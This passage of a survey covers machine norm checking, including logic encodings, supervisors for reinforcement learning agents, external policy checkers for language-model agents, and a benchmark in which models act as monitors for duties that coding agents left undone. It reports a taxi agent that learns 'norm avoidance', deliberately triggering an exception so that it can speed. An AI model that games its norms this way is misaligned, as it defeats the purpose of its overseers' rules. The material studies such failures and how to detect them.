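Answer set programming searches for the best solution given particular facts, rather than for theorems. A program consists of facts and rules, and its answer sets are collections of conclusions that satisfy the rules and contain nothing unsupported. A hard constraint excludes any answer set that violates it, whereas a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first, then at each lower level.

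*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses these penalties to encode norms. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints exclude answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent omits an obligatory action, or the agent does a forbidden one. Each obligation and prohibition carries a small penalty, so the solver favors answer sets without unnecessary ones.

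In this scheme, a conditional norm penalises an answer set if the condition is true and the required action is not obligatory. A contrary-to-duty norm penalises an answer set if the agent does not fulfil the primary duty and the fallback action is not obligatory. The robot's norms become:

| Norm | When the solver adds a penalty |
|---|---|
| Ward norm, with an exception | There is no emergency, and entering is not forbidden |
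| Emergency norm, conditional | There is an emergency, and entering is not obligatory |
| Announcement norm, contrary-to-duty | The robot enters, and announcing itself is not obligatory |

In an emergency, the answer set with the smallest penalty obliges the robot to enter and announce itself. The penalties rank answer sets much as grades rank situations, but nobody has to list the situations in advance.

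The encoding gives up much of the logic. Hatschka and colleagues deliberately leave out parts of standard deontic logic to avoid results such as Ross's paradox. Their solver computes what is obligatory under the facts it receives, but does not prove that a rulebook implies an obligation under every ranking. Designers must also specify the relative importance of every pair of norms. Programs for complicated norms can become large, and duties to maintain a condition are awkward to encode. For example, an agent that must keep a child dry has to avoid pouring water on the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

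The hard constraints also cause a problem for a monitor. Suppose the program includes as a fact, taken from the log, that the robot entered on an ordinary day. Entering cannot then be forbidden in any answer set, since the constraints rule out answer sets in which the agent does something forbidden. The prohibition disappears once the robot has broken it, much as O(¬w|w) is false in F. But the penalty for the ward norm remains, so the monitor has to identify violations from the penalties rather than from the list of obligations.

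Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, encode norms more directly, as hard constraints without special predicates for obligation. An obligation to do p excludes every answer set in which p does not hold, so the announcement norm excludes every answer set in which the robot enters without announcing itself. The encoding is short and easy to read, but the two one-place versions of the announcement norm, O(w → a) and w → Oa, become the same constraint. Gupta and colleagues distinguish them by whether the program evaluates the condition in the current world or in the worlds accessible from it.

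These constraints describe what holds in the worlds that the norms allow. If a designer applied them to the log, the program would have no answer sets once the robot entered the ward, until someone switched off the ward norm. Gupta and colleagues let a program include or exclude individual norms. Permissions fit less well because a permission to do p excludes answer sets in which p is explicitly false. A permission to use the lift would therefore rule out a world in which the robot definitely takes the ramp instead.

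### Which tools can run while an agent acts

The clearest timings for an acting agent come from Hatschka and colleagues, who used their program to supervise a learning agent that plays Pac-Man. With a norm against eating ghosts, the average running time was 6.7 seconds on a laptop, compared with 10.1 seconds for an earlier supervisor built on SPINdle, a prover for defeasible deontic logic. These averages come from 1,000 games and appear to cover a whole game, so a single check would take a fraction of that time. The average was also 6.7 seconds for a more complicated set of norms that included an exception and a duty to pause after eating a ghost. These timings suggest that such a solver could check norms fast enough for a delivery robot that has a modest number of them.

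Isabelle is less suitable for checking norms at run time. Benzmüller and colleagues present the data protection example as evidence that a machine can reason about violations at run time, but they call it only a first assessment. In Parent and Benzmüller's tests, Sledgehammer took more than two seconds per result on average, and a search can end without an answer. A robot at the ward door may have to act before it has an answer, whereas a designer can wait or rephrase the question.

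| Method | What it determines | Reported speed | Best use at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation of a ranking | Compliance | No timing needed for small rankings | While the agent acts |
| SAT translation (Rozplokhas) | Entailment and consistency in all four systems | None | Design |
| Hypersequent search (*Dyadic obligations*) | Entailment and consistency in E | None | Design |
| Isabelle/HOL (Parent and Benzmüller) | Entailment and consistency, including norms with quantifiers | 82 problems in 110 seconds | Design |
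| Weak constraints (Hatschka and colleagues) | The best action under given facts | 6.7 seconds on average | While the agent acts |

A designer can also run the slow proofs before a robot goes into service and store the obligations for each context in a table for the robot to look up. This is practical for the hospital robot, whose contexts depend on only a few facts, such as whether there is an emergency and whether the robot is already in the ward. It becomes impractical when there are many independent facts, because each new one can double the size of the table.

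## Tests with learning agents and language-model agents

Researchers have tested norm checking on game-playing agents, simulated taxis, rescue vehicles and agents built on language models. None of the six works discussed here runs a ranking-based dyadic logic on an acting agent. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, and Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, write norms with a two-place operator, but they use defeasible rules or competing arguments to decide whether a norm applies. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, rank situations from better to worse but have no operator for conditional obligation. The other three works use an answer set program, a policy language and the judgment of language models.

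Most of these trials count violations with the same norms that guided the agent. A low count therefore shows that the agent obeyed the checker, but the checker could still have missed violations or raised false alarms. Measuring the checker's accuracy requires cases for which someone else has already established the correct verdict.

### The normative supervisor

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced the normative supervisor in 2021. It is a separate program that restricts the choices of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring in each state. Before every move, the supervisor goes through four steps:

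1. It receives the current state as a list of simple facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It combines these facts with the norms into a theory of defeasible deontic logic and adds that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. The prover SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor returns the actions that comply, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward. If no action complies, a further module scores each action by how much of the norm set it violates, and the agent chooses among the least bad.

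Defeasible deontic logic has strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which hold unless something counts against them. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but not establish one. An explicit permission works as a defeater. For example, a permission to turn right at a red light when it is safe blocks the general prohibition on proceeding. The norms can also include definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding". SPINdle's running time grows only linearly with the size of the theory, and nobody has to rank situations. The hospital would give the emergency norm priority over the ward norm.

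The test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a large pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" norms forbid this, so the agent has to give up points to comply. The "vegetarian" norms protect only the blue ghost.

In 2023, Hatschka and colleagues compared the 2021 supervisor with their answer set version. They trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. They also tried a "weak vegan" set of norms, under which Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost after it has eaten any ghost, and must pause for one move after each ghost it eats.

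| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | SPINdle (2021) | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Answer set program | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | SPINdle (2021) | 94.01% | 1,413.80 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Vegetarian | Answer set program | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 |
| Weak vegan | Answer set program | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

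For comparison, an unsupervised agent that Neufeld trained on 300 games in a similar two-ghost maze scored 1,545.91 on average and ate 0.823 blue and 0.846 orange ghosts per game. Supervision therefore removed nearly all violations but lowered the score by about a fifth. Under the vegetarian norms, the answer set version won fewer games than the original supervisor, probably because its Pac-Man will lose a game rather than eat the blue ghost.

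The game program counts eaten ghosts independently of the supervisor, so these figures partly test detection. Some of the remaining violations were unavoidable because Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. In other cases, Pac-Man and a ghost reached a large pellet at the same moment. The supervisor missed these violations because it evaluates the state before the move, when the ghost was not yet edible. The counts do not measure how often a supervisor blocked a harmless move. The answer set version must do this fairly often, since it forbids any move that could lead to eating a ghost, and the ghosts move unpredictably.

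### Learning from violations

A supervisor that only blocks actions does not help the agent plan. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start. In the 2022 version, the supervisor therefore evaluates the agent's actions during training. If SPINdle can prove that action a is forbidden in state s, the agent receives a fixed penalty p, and otherwise 0. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future reward and future penalties.

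Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. One adds them, with a weight on the penalties. The other gives compliance strict priority, so the agent first selects the actions with the smallest expected penalty and then takes the most rewarding of these. The size of p does not affect which behaviour minimises violations, because replacing p with another penalty q multiplies every expected penalty by the same positive number, q/p, and the order of the options stays the same. The designer therefore does not have to work out how large the penalty for each violation should be, although the weighted version still needs a large enough weight.

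The main experiment used a 5-by-3 grid with a single ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. The norm, more abstract than before, was that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The two ways of combining the estimates led to identical behaviour, so they share a row in the table.

| Training | Supervisor blocks actions in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
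|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Rewards only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Rewards and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Rewards and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone cut the violations to a sixth, or about 142 eaten ghosts in 1,000 games. Blocking alone removed the violations but made the agent play badly, because it had never learned to win without eating ghosts. With both penalties and blocking, the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, in a collision at the large pellet, and had the best score of the four setups.

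Two further tests show that a correct verdict from the prover does not ensure that the agent behaves as intended. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent in the small grid again ate it exactly as often as an agent trained without norms. In the larger maze, the permission at first had no effect, because the agent estimated its rewards and penalties from a few state features that did not distinguish the blue ghost from the orange one. After Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game. The strict-priority agent failed in the larger maze because it stayed at its starting point, where it could not violate any norms.

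The method also handles poorly a kind of case that dyadic logic handles well. Suppose the hospital robot can stay out of the ward, enter with an announcement or enter silently. The ward norm requires it to stay out. Since the robot can take only one action, the theory then strictly forbids both kinds of entry, and this overrides the announcement norm. The robot receives the same penalty for both, so training cannot teach it to prefer announcing itself. The ranking used earlier places the two kinds of entry in different grades.

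Overridden norms also pose a problem, because the agent receives no penalty for acting against them. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but not for an agent whose own actions caused the conflict.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's thesis of March 2026 builds on this work. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, is named after Pinocchio, and a set of advisers plays the role of the puppet's conscience, Jiminy Cricket. Each adviser, or avatar, represents a stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. The avatars do not select actions for the agent. They judge the state that results from each action:

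1. The system turns the new state into facts, and the avatars turn the facts into arguments.
2. For each norm, the system combines the avatars' arguments into a graph that records which arguments attack which.
3. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects those that they attack, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. If the norm is among the accepted arguments and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. Otherwise, it receives 0.

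One norm forbids stopping on the road, F(stop | on road). The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm. If a parking space is nearby, the police avatar can attack the company's argument, which reinstates the norm.

As in Neufeld's strict-priority version, the agent learns separate estimates of reward and violations. It first minimises expected violations, then maximises reward. The designer can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident.

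Alcaraz tested the design on a taxi in a 10-by-10 grid with three norms, which forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. In the basic version, the taxi learned a route without violations that earned 77 of the 79 points possible for such a route. It missed two points because it tracked time only coarsely and could not tell exactly when morning ended. In another version, a simulated human sometimes reinstated the speed limit when the taxi would otherwise have been exempt, and the taxi learned to obey. An agent allowed one violation took a short cut over the pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

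These results show that an agent can learn to satisfy the judge, but not that the judge is right, since no one outside the system labelled the taxi's behaviour. In one test, the judge passed behaviour that a human supervisor would probably reject.

### Agents that avoid norms

In that test, waiting reduced the reward only after the taxi had picked up its passenger. The norms allowed a taxi to speed if it was late, and a taxi counted as late if it was carrying a passenger in the evening. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect the passenger so that it could speed. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, without violating any norms.

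Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent formally complies with a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately bringing about an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. The guest who leaves her coffee machine on and the robot that sets off the emergency alarm are also cases of norm avoidance. The taxi example shows that an agent can learn such a strategy through ordinary reward learning, without anyone having designed it to look for loopholes.

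A checker that tests each action against the obligations then in force cannot detect norm avoidance, because no single action breaks a norm. Alcaraz proposes tracking who caused the exception that defeats the norm. An agent is responsible for a norm's defeat if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent should not benefit from an exception it is responsible for, unless it created the exception while properly pursuing some other goal. Even when the exception has an outside cause, the agent should take a compliant route if there is one. The formal definition, as printed, excuses the agent only if there is both an outside cause and a legitimate goal, but the worked cases accept either.

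The thesis compares four ways for an agent to choose its actions in six small cases with no element of chance:

| Priorities, from first to last | Cases with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Few violations, no use of exceptions the agent caused, reward | 4 of 6 |
| As above, but with reaching goals and general compliance ahead of reward | 5 of 6 |
| As above, but excusing exceptions caused while pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

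In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. An agent that only maximises reward waits at a stop to collect extra passengers and then speeds, while the other three agents leave on time. In another case, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal share of a local pool. A household that uses less to give energy to its neighbours meets this condition for a good reason, and only the last method then lets it buy from the grid.

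Alcaraz decided which behaviour was correct in each case, and acknowledged that someone who disagrees about the generous household might prefer the third method. Six cases with a few states each are enough to show that the methods differ, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would avoid norms in a realistic environment. The last two methods also require the designer to specify which states are goals.

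### Conflicting obligations in search and rescue

In September 2026, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues reported experiments in which a rescue vehicle has to save a particular victim but finds others on the way. Some areas are hazardous, and entering them violates a norm. These experiments come closest to the semantics of dyadic logic, because their "deontic" agent uses a preference relation over states. Before each step, the agent compares the state its planned action would produce with the states its other available actions would produce, and it switches to another action if that action leads to a strictly better state.

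In dyadic terms, the context consists of the states that the agent can reach in one step. The ranking only places a state in which the vehicle avoids a hazard above an otherwise equivalent state in which it enters one. The agent also replaces only its next action and does not replan, so the check would not detect in advance a violation that becomes unavoidable several moves later.

The study ran five kinds of agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. Every victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two victims at once. The last column shows how often each agent saved the assigned victim when entering a hazard zone added no time.

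| Agent | Rescues other victims on the way | Avoids hazard zones | Saved the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazards committed no violations in any run. The dutiful agent saved 1.540 victims on average, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Checking the deadline before a detour therefore increased both total rescues and promises kept.

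The amoral agent always saved the assigned victim, driving through hazards where necessary. The deontic agent lost 189 of these victims in 1,000 runs because, by design, it always follows the hazard norm when it conflicts with the assigned rescue. Its lack of violations does not reflect the rescues it gave up. In a second set of runs, entering a hazardous cell took six time units instead of one, so the direct route was often slower. The deontic agent then saved the assigned victim more often than the amoral agent, in 81.3% of runs compared with 72.6%.

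The experiments show that when duties compete, counting violations can be a poor way to judge which agent behaved best. They reveal little about detection, because a violation is a move into a marked cell and the agent can look up which cells are marked.

### Policies checked outside a language model

An agent built on a language model can send messages, install software or move money, and including the rules in its instructions does not guarantee that it will follow them. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, therefore place the checker outside the model. Their prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, then proceeds in three steps:

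1. It reduces the request to an agent, an action and a resource, and discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
2. A logic engine compares the request with the policy and answers "permit", "prohibit" or "deny by default", together with any duties that come with a permission.
3. The surrounding software carries out the action or blocks it. The language model has no part in this decision.

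The policies use Rei, a deontic policy language that predates language-model agents. Besides plain permissions and prohibitions, it can express three things that common industrial policy languages mostly cannot:

- **Attached obligations.** An agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the chief information security officer.
- **Waivers.** A payments agent must report certain large transactions to the authorities, but not if the other party is legally exempt.
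- **Priorities between named rules.** A company forbids agents to export regulated data, but an agent with approval from a specified compliance authority may do so.

The engine can also reason about categories. Once somebody classifies genetic test results as health information, a ban on reading protected health information covers them without being rewritten.

An attached obligation resembles a conditional obligation, O(notify|install), but its logic is different. In this logic, a permission is an explicit rule, not just the absence of a prohibition. The engine denies any action that no rule permits, so a robot whose norms do not mention filming could not film patients.

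AgenticRei also treats prohibitions and obligations differently. It makes prohibitions hard constraints by blocking forbidden actions, so duties that apply after someone breaks a prohibition do not arise, at least for actions that pass through the checker. Obligations remain soft constraints because the system cannot force the agent to perform a duty, such as sending a notification. It can only register the duty with a deadline and raise an alert if the deadline passes. Joshi and colleagues propose signed digital receipts as proof that the agent has done its duty, but what should count as proof is still an open question.

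In preliminary measurements with all the software on a single machine, a complete decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the logical query. The prototype only simulates credential checking. It matches the issuer's name but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so it could not detect a forged approval. Integration with the software that runs agents in production was still under way in June 2026.

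The paper demonstrates AgenticRei on five worked policies but does not measure its accuracy on a set of labelled cases. The examples show that the language can express the rules and that the engine can return the intended verdicts quickly. They do not test the first step, in which the system reduces a request to an action and a resource. If that step assigned a patient's record to the wrong category, the engine would apply the rules correctly to an incorrect description of the request.

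### Duties left undone

An agent's log records the forbidden actions it took but not the required actions it omitted. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can find such omissions in the records of coding agents. In one of their examples, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The option worked, and the agent had done nothing forbidden. But it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could stay valid indefinitely.

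Omissions of this kind seem to be common. Feng and colleagues examined runs that passed the functional tests in SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled 56.92% of GLM-5.3's runs as containing a neglected duty and 30.00% as containing a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%.

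Their benchmark, ObligationBench, appeared in October 2026 and consists of 240 recorded runs. Half end with at least one duty left undone, 339 duties in all, and the other half with none. GPT-5.6-Sol proposed the labels, and two experienced software engineers reviewed and corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list of duties for 82.2% of the runs before discussing their differences. This is the only one of the six works that measures detection against labels established separately from the tested models' answers.

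Each model receives the task and the full record and must list the duties that the agent neglected. Recall is the share of the neglected duties that the model lists, and precision is the share of the listed duties that the agent actually neglected. An exact match requires the complete list with no errors. The table shows six of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Exact match | False alarms on runs with no neglected duty |
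|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 73.45% | 48.97% | 9.17% | 20.83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.63% | 47.79% | 9.17% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.08% | 32.15% | 10.00% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 40.43% | 5.60% | 0.83% | 16.67% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 82.98% | 57.52% | 21.67% | 10.83% |

When the general-purpose models reported an omission, it was usually real, but even the best of them missed more than half of the real omissions. Newer models may well do better. The guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama-Guard, which developers train specifically to monitor safety, did worse, probably because their training concentrates on forbidden content and actions. Llama-Guard raised no false alarms only because it never reported a neglected duty.

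Feng and colleagues trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 artificial examples. For each example, they first specified the neglected duties and then had GPT-5.6-Sol write a matching record. When GPT-5.6-Sol instead generated the records and duties together, the same training produced an exact match in only 8.33% of cases.

Models missed more neglected duties when the duties arose early. Averaged over five general-purpose models, recall was 42.82% when the agent took at most four actions after the first neglected duty arose, and 25.48% when it took more than sixteen. Recall also fell from 58.33% for runs with one neglected duty to 23.56% for runs with five. A program that registers each duty when it arises, as AgenticRei does, should not miss a duty because it arose early.

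However, such a program needs the norms in advance, and ObligationBench does not supply any. Many of its duties are conditional. For example, if the agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file, it ought to delete the file afterwards. A model can miss this duty because it fails to identify that the norm applies, or because it identifies the norm but fails to detect that the file is still there. The benchmark cannot separate these errors, so its scores are not comparable with those of a logical checker, which is given the norm.

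The study also relies unusually heavily on GPT-5.6-Sol, which selected the runs for labelling, drafted the labels, wrote the training examples and decided whether a model's wording matched the reference list. The engineers could correct its labels but did not see the runs it had filtered out, so the benchmark may lack the kinds of omission that GPT-5.6-Sol tends to overlook.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether finding neglected duties makes an agent safer. When a coding agent first tried to finish a task, they gave it the guard model's list of these duties and let it continue. On 186 SusVibes tasks, guidance from ObligationGuard raised the share of tasks the agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

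## From written rules and incomplete observations to a usable specification

A logical checker needs norms, a ranking of situations and a record of what happened. In a hospital, the norms are in a policy document, the cameras do not cover every corridor, and nobody has ranked the situations.

### Building the ranking

The robot's ranking was easy to write by hand because it has only eight situations, but twenty yes-or-no facts give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations. A designer therefore has to describe a ranking that large indirectly and have a program compute how any two situations compare.

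One option is to write a short list of descriptions of acceptable conduct, strictest first, in which each description implies the next. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) uses such a list, called a priority graph, to rank situations. One situation is at least as good as another if it fits every description the other fits. The descriptions "there is no emergency and the robot stays out" and "either that, or the robot enters and announces itself" reproduce the robot's three grades. The list stays short no matter how many other facts there are, but the designer still has to choose the grades.

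The ranking can also come from the norms themselves. Parent compares three ways to derive it. The simplest counts the norms broken in each situation. The second, which Daniel Lehmann developed for reasoning about what is normal, compares violations of the more specific norms first and uses the general ones only to break ties. The third, from James Delgrande, ignores a norm wherever a more specific one overrides it.

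A fourth method uses conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) applied to norms. A CP-net has a small table for each fact, showing which value is better given certain other facts, with everything else equal. For the robot, staying out is better than entering except in an emergency, when entering is better. If it enters, announcing itself is better than silence. The designer has to write the emergency into the ward norm as an exception, because the two norms would otherwise rank the same pair of situations in opposite ways. Comparing two situations can be hard in a large network, but it is fast when the dependencies form a tree, as the robot's do.

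The next table applies the four methods to the robot's norms, using the maximal reading of "best".

| Method | No facts given | Emergency | Emergency, loudspeaker broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count broken norms | Ought to stay out | May do either | Ought to stay out |
| Specific norms first | Ought to stay out | Ought to enter | Ought to stay out |
| Ignore overridden norms | May do either | Ought to enter | May do either |
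| CP-net | May do either | Ought to enter | Ought to enter |

The last column contains all three possible answers. A silent rescue breaks the ward norm and the announcement norm, while staying out breaks only the emergency norm, so counting violations favours staying out. Putting specific norms first gives the same result, because each option breaks one specific norm and the ward norm then decides between them. If the ward norm doesn't count during an emergency, each option breaks one norm and neither is better. The CP-net compares entering with staying out while the loudspeaker remains broken, so the missing announcement makes no difference.

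Parent uses the second method only to rank normality, and rejects it for obligations because it still counts a properly handled emergency as worse than an ordinary day. None of the methods can recover what the hospital wants when the loudspeaker breaks, because the three norms do not determine this. A program is most useful here if it runs several methods, lists the contexts in which they disagree, and leaves the hospital to add a norm for each context that matters.

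### Contrary-to-duty obligations in the EU AI Act

Finding the norms in a legal text is harder than the hospital example suggests. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) analysed the European Union's law on AI systems, in force since August 2024, to find out what a formal version would need. Obligations in the Act mostly use "shall", prohibitions use "shall not", and permissions use "may" or "is empowered to". These words are not fully reliable signs of a norm, since "shall" in a legal act can also create or define something without imposing a duty.

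The Act contains contrary-to-duty obligations. Providers of high-risk AI systems have to ensure that their systems comply with its requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that a system already on the market does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak arranges these duties in the form of Chisholm's puzzle:

- High-risk systems ought to comply.
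- If a system does not comply, the provider ought to take corrective action.
- If a system complies, the provider must not take corrective action.
- The system does not comply.

The third statement completes Chisholm's pattern, but it is stronger than anything in Article 20. Lawniczak acknowledges that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". Under "must not", a checker would report a violation if a provider recalled a compliant system as a precaution. In dyadic notation, with k for compliance and c for corrective action, "must not" is O(¬c|k) and "need not" is P(¬c|k).

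Under Article 36, one party's failure creates a duty for another, as with the robot and the technician. A notified body assesses whether AI systems conform to the Act, and a notifying authority supervises it. If the authority concludes that the body no longer meets its requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

The words "no longer" are also ambiguous. Lawniczak points out that, read strictly, the body only had to meet the requirements before its designation. Failing to meet them later would then violate nothing, and the authority's duty to investigate would be an ordinary conditional obligation. One can also read the requirements as continuing after designation, which makes the duty to investigate a contrary-to-duty obligation. A designer has to choose between these readings before writing a formula, because the choice determines whether a checker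 reports a body that stops meeting the requirements.

Lawniczak used Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic to encode Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices, and a selection of contrary-to-duty examples in Isabelle. Isabelle's tools found the examples consistent, proved the expected conclusions and found counterexamples to false ones. These results are encouraging, but the printed code for the Article 20 example uses an ordinary "if" followed by a one-place obligation instead of the two-place operator. This is the form w → Oa that caused trouble for the announcement norm. Isabelle can therefore derive the provider's fallback duty by ordinary "if–then" reasoning, so the example barely tests the dyadic part of the logic.

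Adding agents was less successful. Lawniczak tried two extensions of the logic. The first, which has a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, handled contrary-to-duty obligations, but the model finder produced no model with more than two situations. The second has a single operator that takes the agent as an input, so it can express duties for particular groups. It did not handle contrary-to-duty obligations as well, and the model finder produced only models with one situation, too few to contain both compliance and violation. The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

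Dyadic logic can express that compliance is best and correction second best, but by itself it cannot express who must make the correction, when it is due, or that the duty depends on what the provider has reason to think. For a small set of articles, a designer can work around the inability to say who must act by using separate letters for "the provider recalls the system" and "the authority suspends the body" and listing who controls each. The timed logics described earlier can express the deadlines.

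### Vague terms and unstated exceptions in traffic rules

Traffic rules are closer to what an autonomous agent has to follow, and researchers have encoded more of them. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They left out rules that do not concern autonomous cars, such as the one against drivers wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts, which produced a program with 313 rules. A car reports its beliefs, its intentions and whether the situation is standard or an emergency, and the program returns the actions that the rules require ("must") or recommend ("should"). The program is a rule system rather than a dyadic logic, but a dyadic specification would also have to start from the text of the Highway Code.

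Rule 226 changed meaning when it was translated into a program. The rule requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, "generally" when they cannot see more than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. In the program, the first part became "headlights must be on, fog lights should be on". This turns the permission to use fog lights into a recommendation, so a checker using the program's output would flag a driver who left them off.

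The program also relies on the car to report whether visibility is "seriously reduced", a vague term, so two cars in the same fog could receive different advice. The usual alternative is a numerical threshold. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes temporal logics that return the margin by which a car keeps or breaks such a limit, which suits rules about a "sufficient" distance. With a minimum distance of 50 metres, 49 metres would be a small violation and 5 metres a large one. Choosing the threshold is still a legal judgment, and the survey recommends having legal experts check that the choice is defensible.

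Exceptions are often missing from the rule they limit. Most of the Highway Code does not apply in emergencies, so Collenette and colleagues label every rule "standard" or "emergency". They also found an implicit hierarchy in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override the everyday rules. Their program does not model this hierarchy or check whether its recommendations conflict, and it leaves the final decision to the car. In a dyadic specification, a norm such as "stop at a red light" would need an exception for an officer waving the car through, even if the written rule does not include one.

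Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks" as one remedy. A rulebook ranks rules by importance, and when a car cannot follow two rules at once, it breaks the less important one. For example, it leaves the centre of its lane to avoid a collision. A ranking is easier to maintain than writing every exception into every rule. The rules must still be encoded, and the survey notes that researchers often begin with a subset, such as highway driving, because encoding an entire traffic code is arduous.

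### Permission and unregulated acts

Even a faithful translation leaves acts that no rule mentions. Calegari and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary town of cat lovers. Its rules forbid dogs and expressly allow people to have a cat or not, but do not mention bobcats. John thinks he may keep a bobcat because nobody has forbidden it, while the mayor thinks he should have asked.

An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it and strongly permitted if a norm expressly allows it. In dyadic deontic logic, P(B|A) expresses weak permission because it is defined as ¬O(¬B|A). *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) adds a separate operator for strong permission and an axiom that whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted.

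A robot that films patients, which no hospital norm mentions, passes a checker that accepts weak permission and fails one that requires strong permission. A ranking cannot show which kind of permission the robot has. If filming makes no situation better or worse, some of the best situations include it, and P(f|⊤) is true whether the hospital approved filming or never thought about it. (Here f means that the robot films.)

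A prover that works from the list of norms can distinguish unregulated acts from permitted or forbidden ones. P(f|⊤) follows from the list if the hospital has permitted filming, and O(¬f|⊤) follows if it has banned it. If filming is unregulated, neither formula follows, because some rankings that satisfy all the norms make filming worse and others do not. A checker can then report "unregulated" and refer the case to a person. CP-nets record the same distinction in the ranking itself. For example, having a cat, which is permitted, is as good as not having one, but situations with and without a bobcat, which is unregulated, are incomparable. In formulas from Calegari and colleagues, the condition comes first, so O(d|f) means that if there is a dog, there should be a fence.

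Strong and weak permissions also behave differently when the norms change. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) describes how strong permissions often serve in law as exceptions to general prohibitions, such as a permission to enter a restricted area. If the hospital bans all recording, a weak permission to film disappears. But if the hospital had expressly permitted filming for staff training, the ban would conflict with that permission, and somebody would have to decide whether the permission survives as an exception.

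"The robot may use the lift or the ramp" normally means that the robot may choose between them, but under the weak definition of permission the sentence is true even if the lift is forbidden. In the 2019 paper, a strong permission to use the lift or the ramp implies a strong permission to use the lift only if using the lift is at least weakly permitted.

### Limited observation and unverifiable norms

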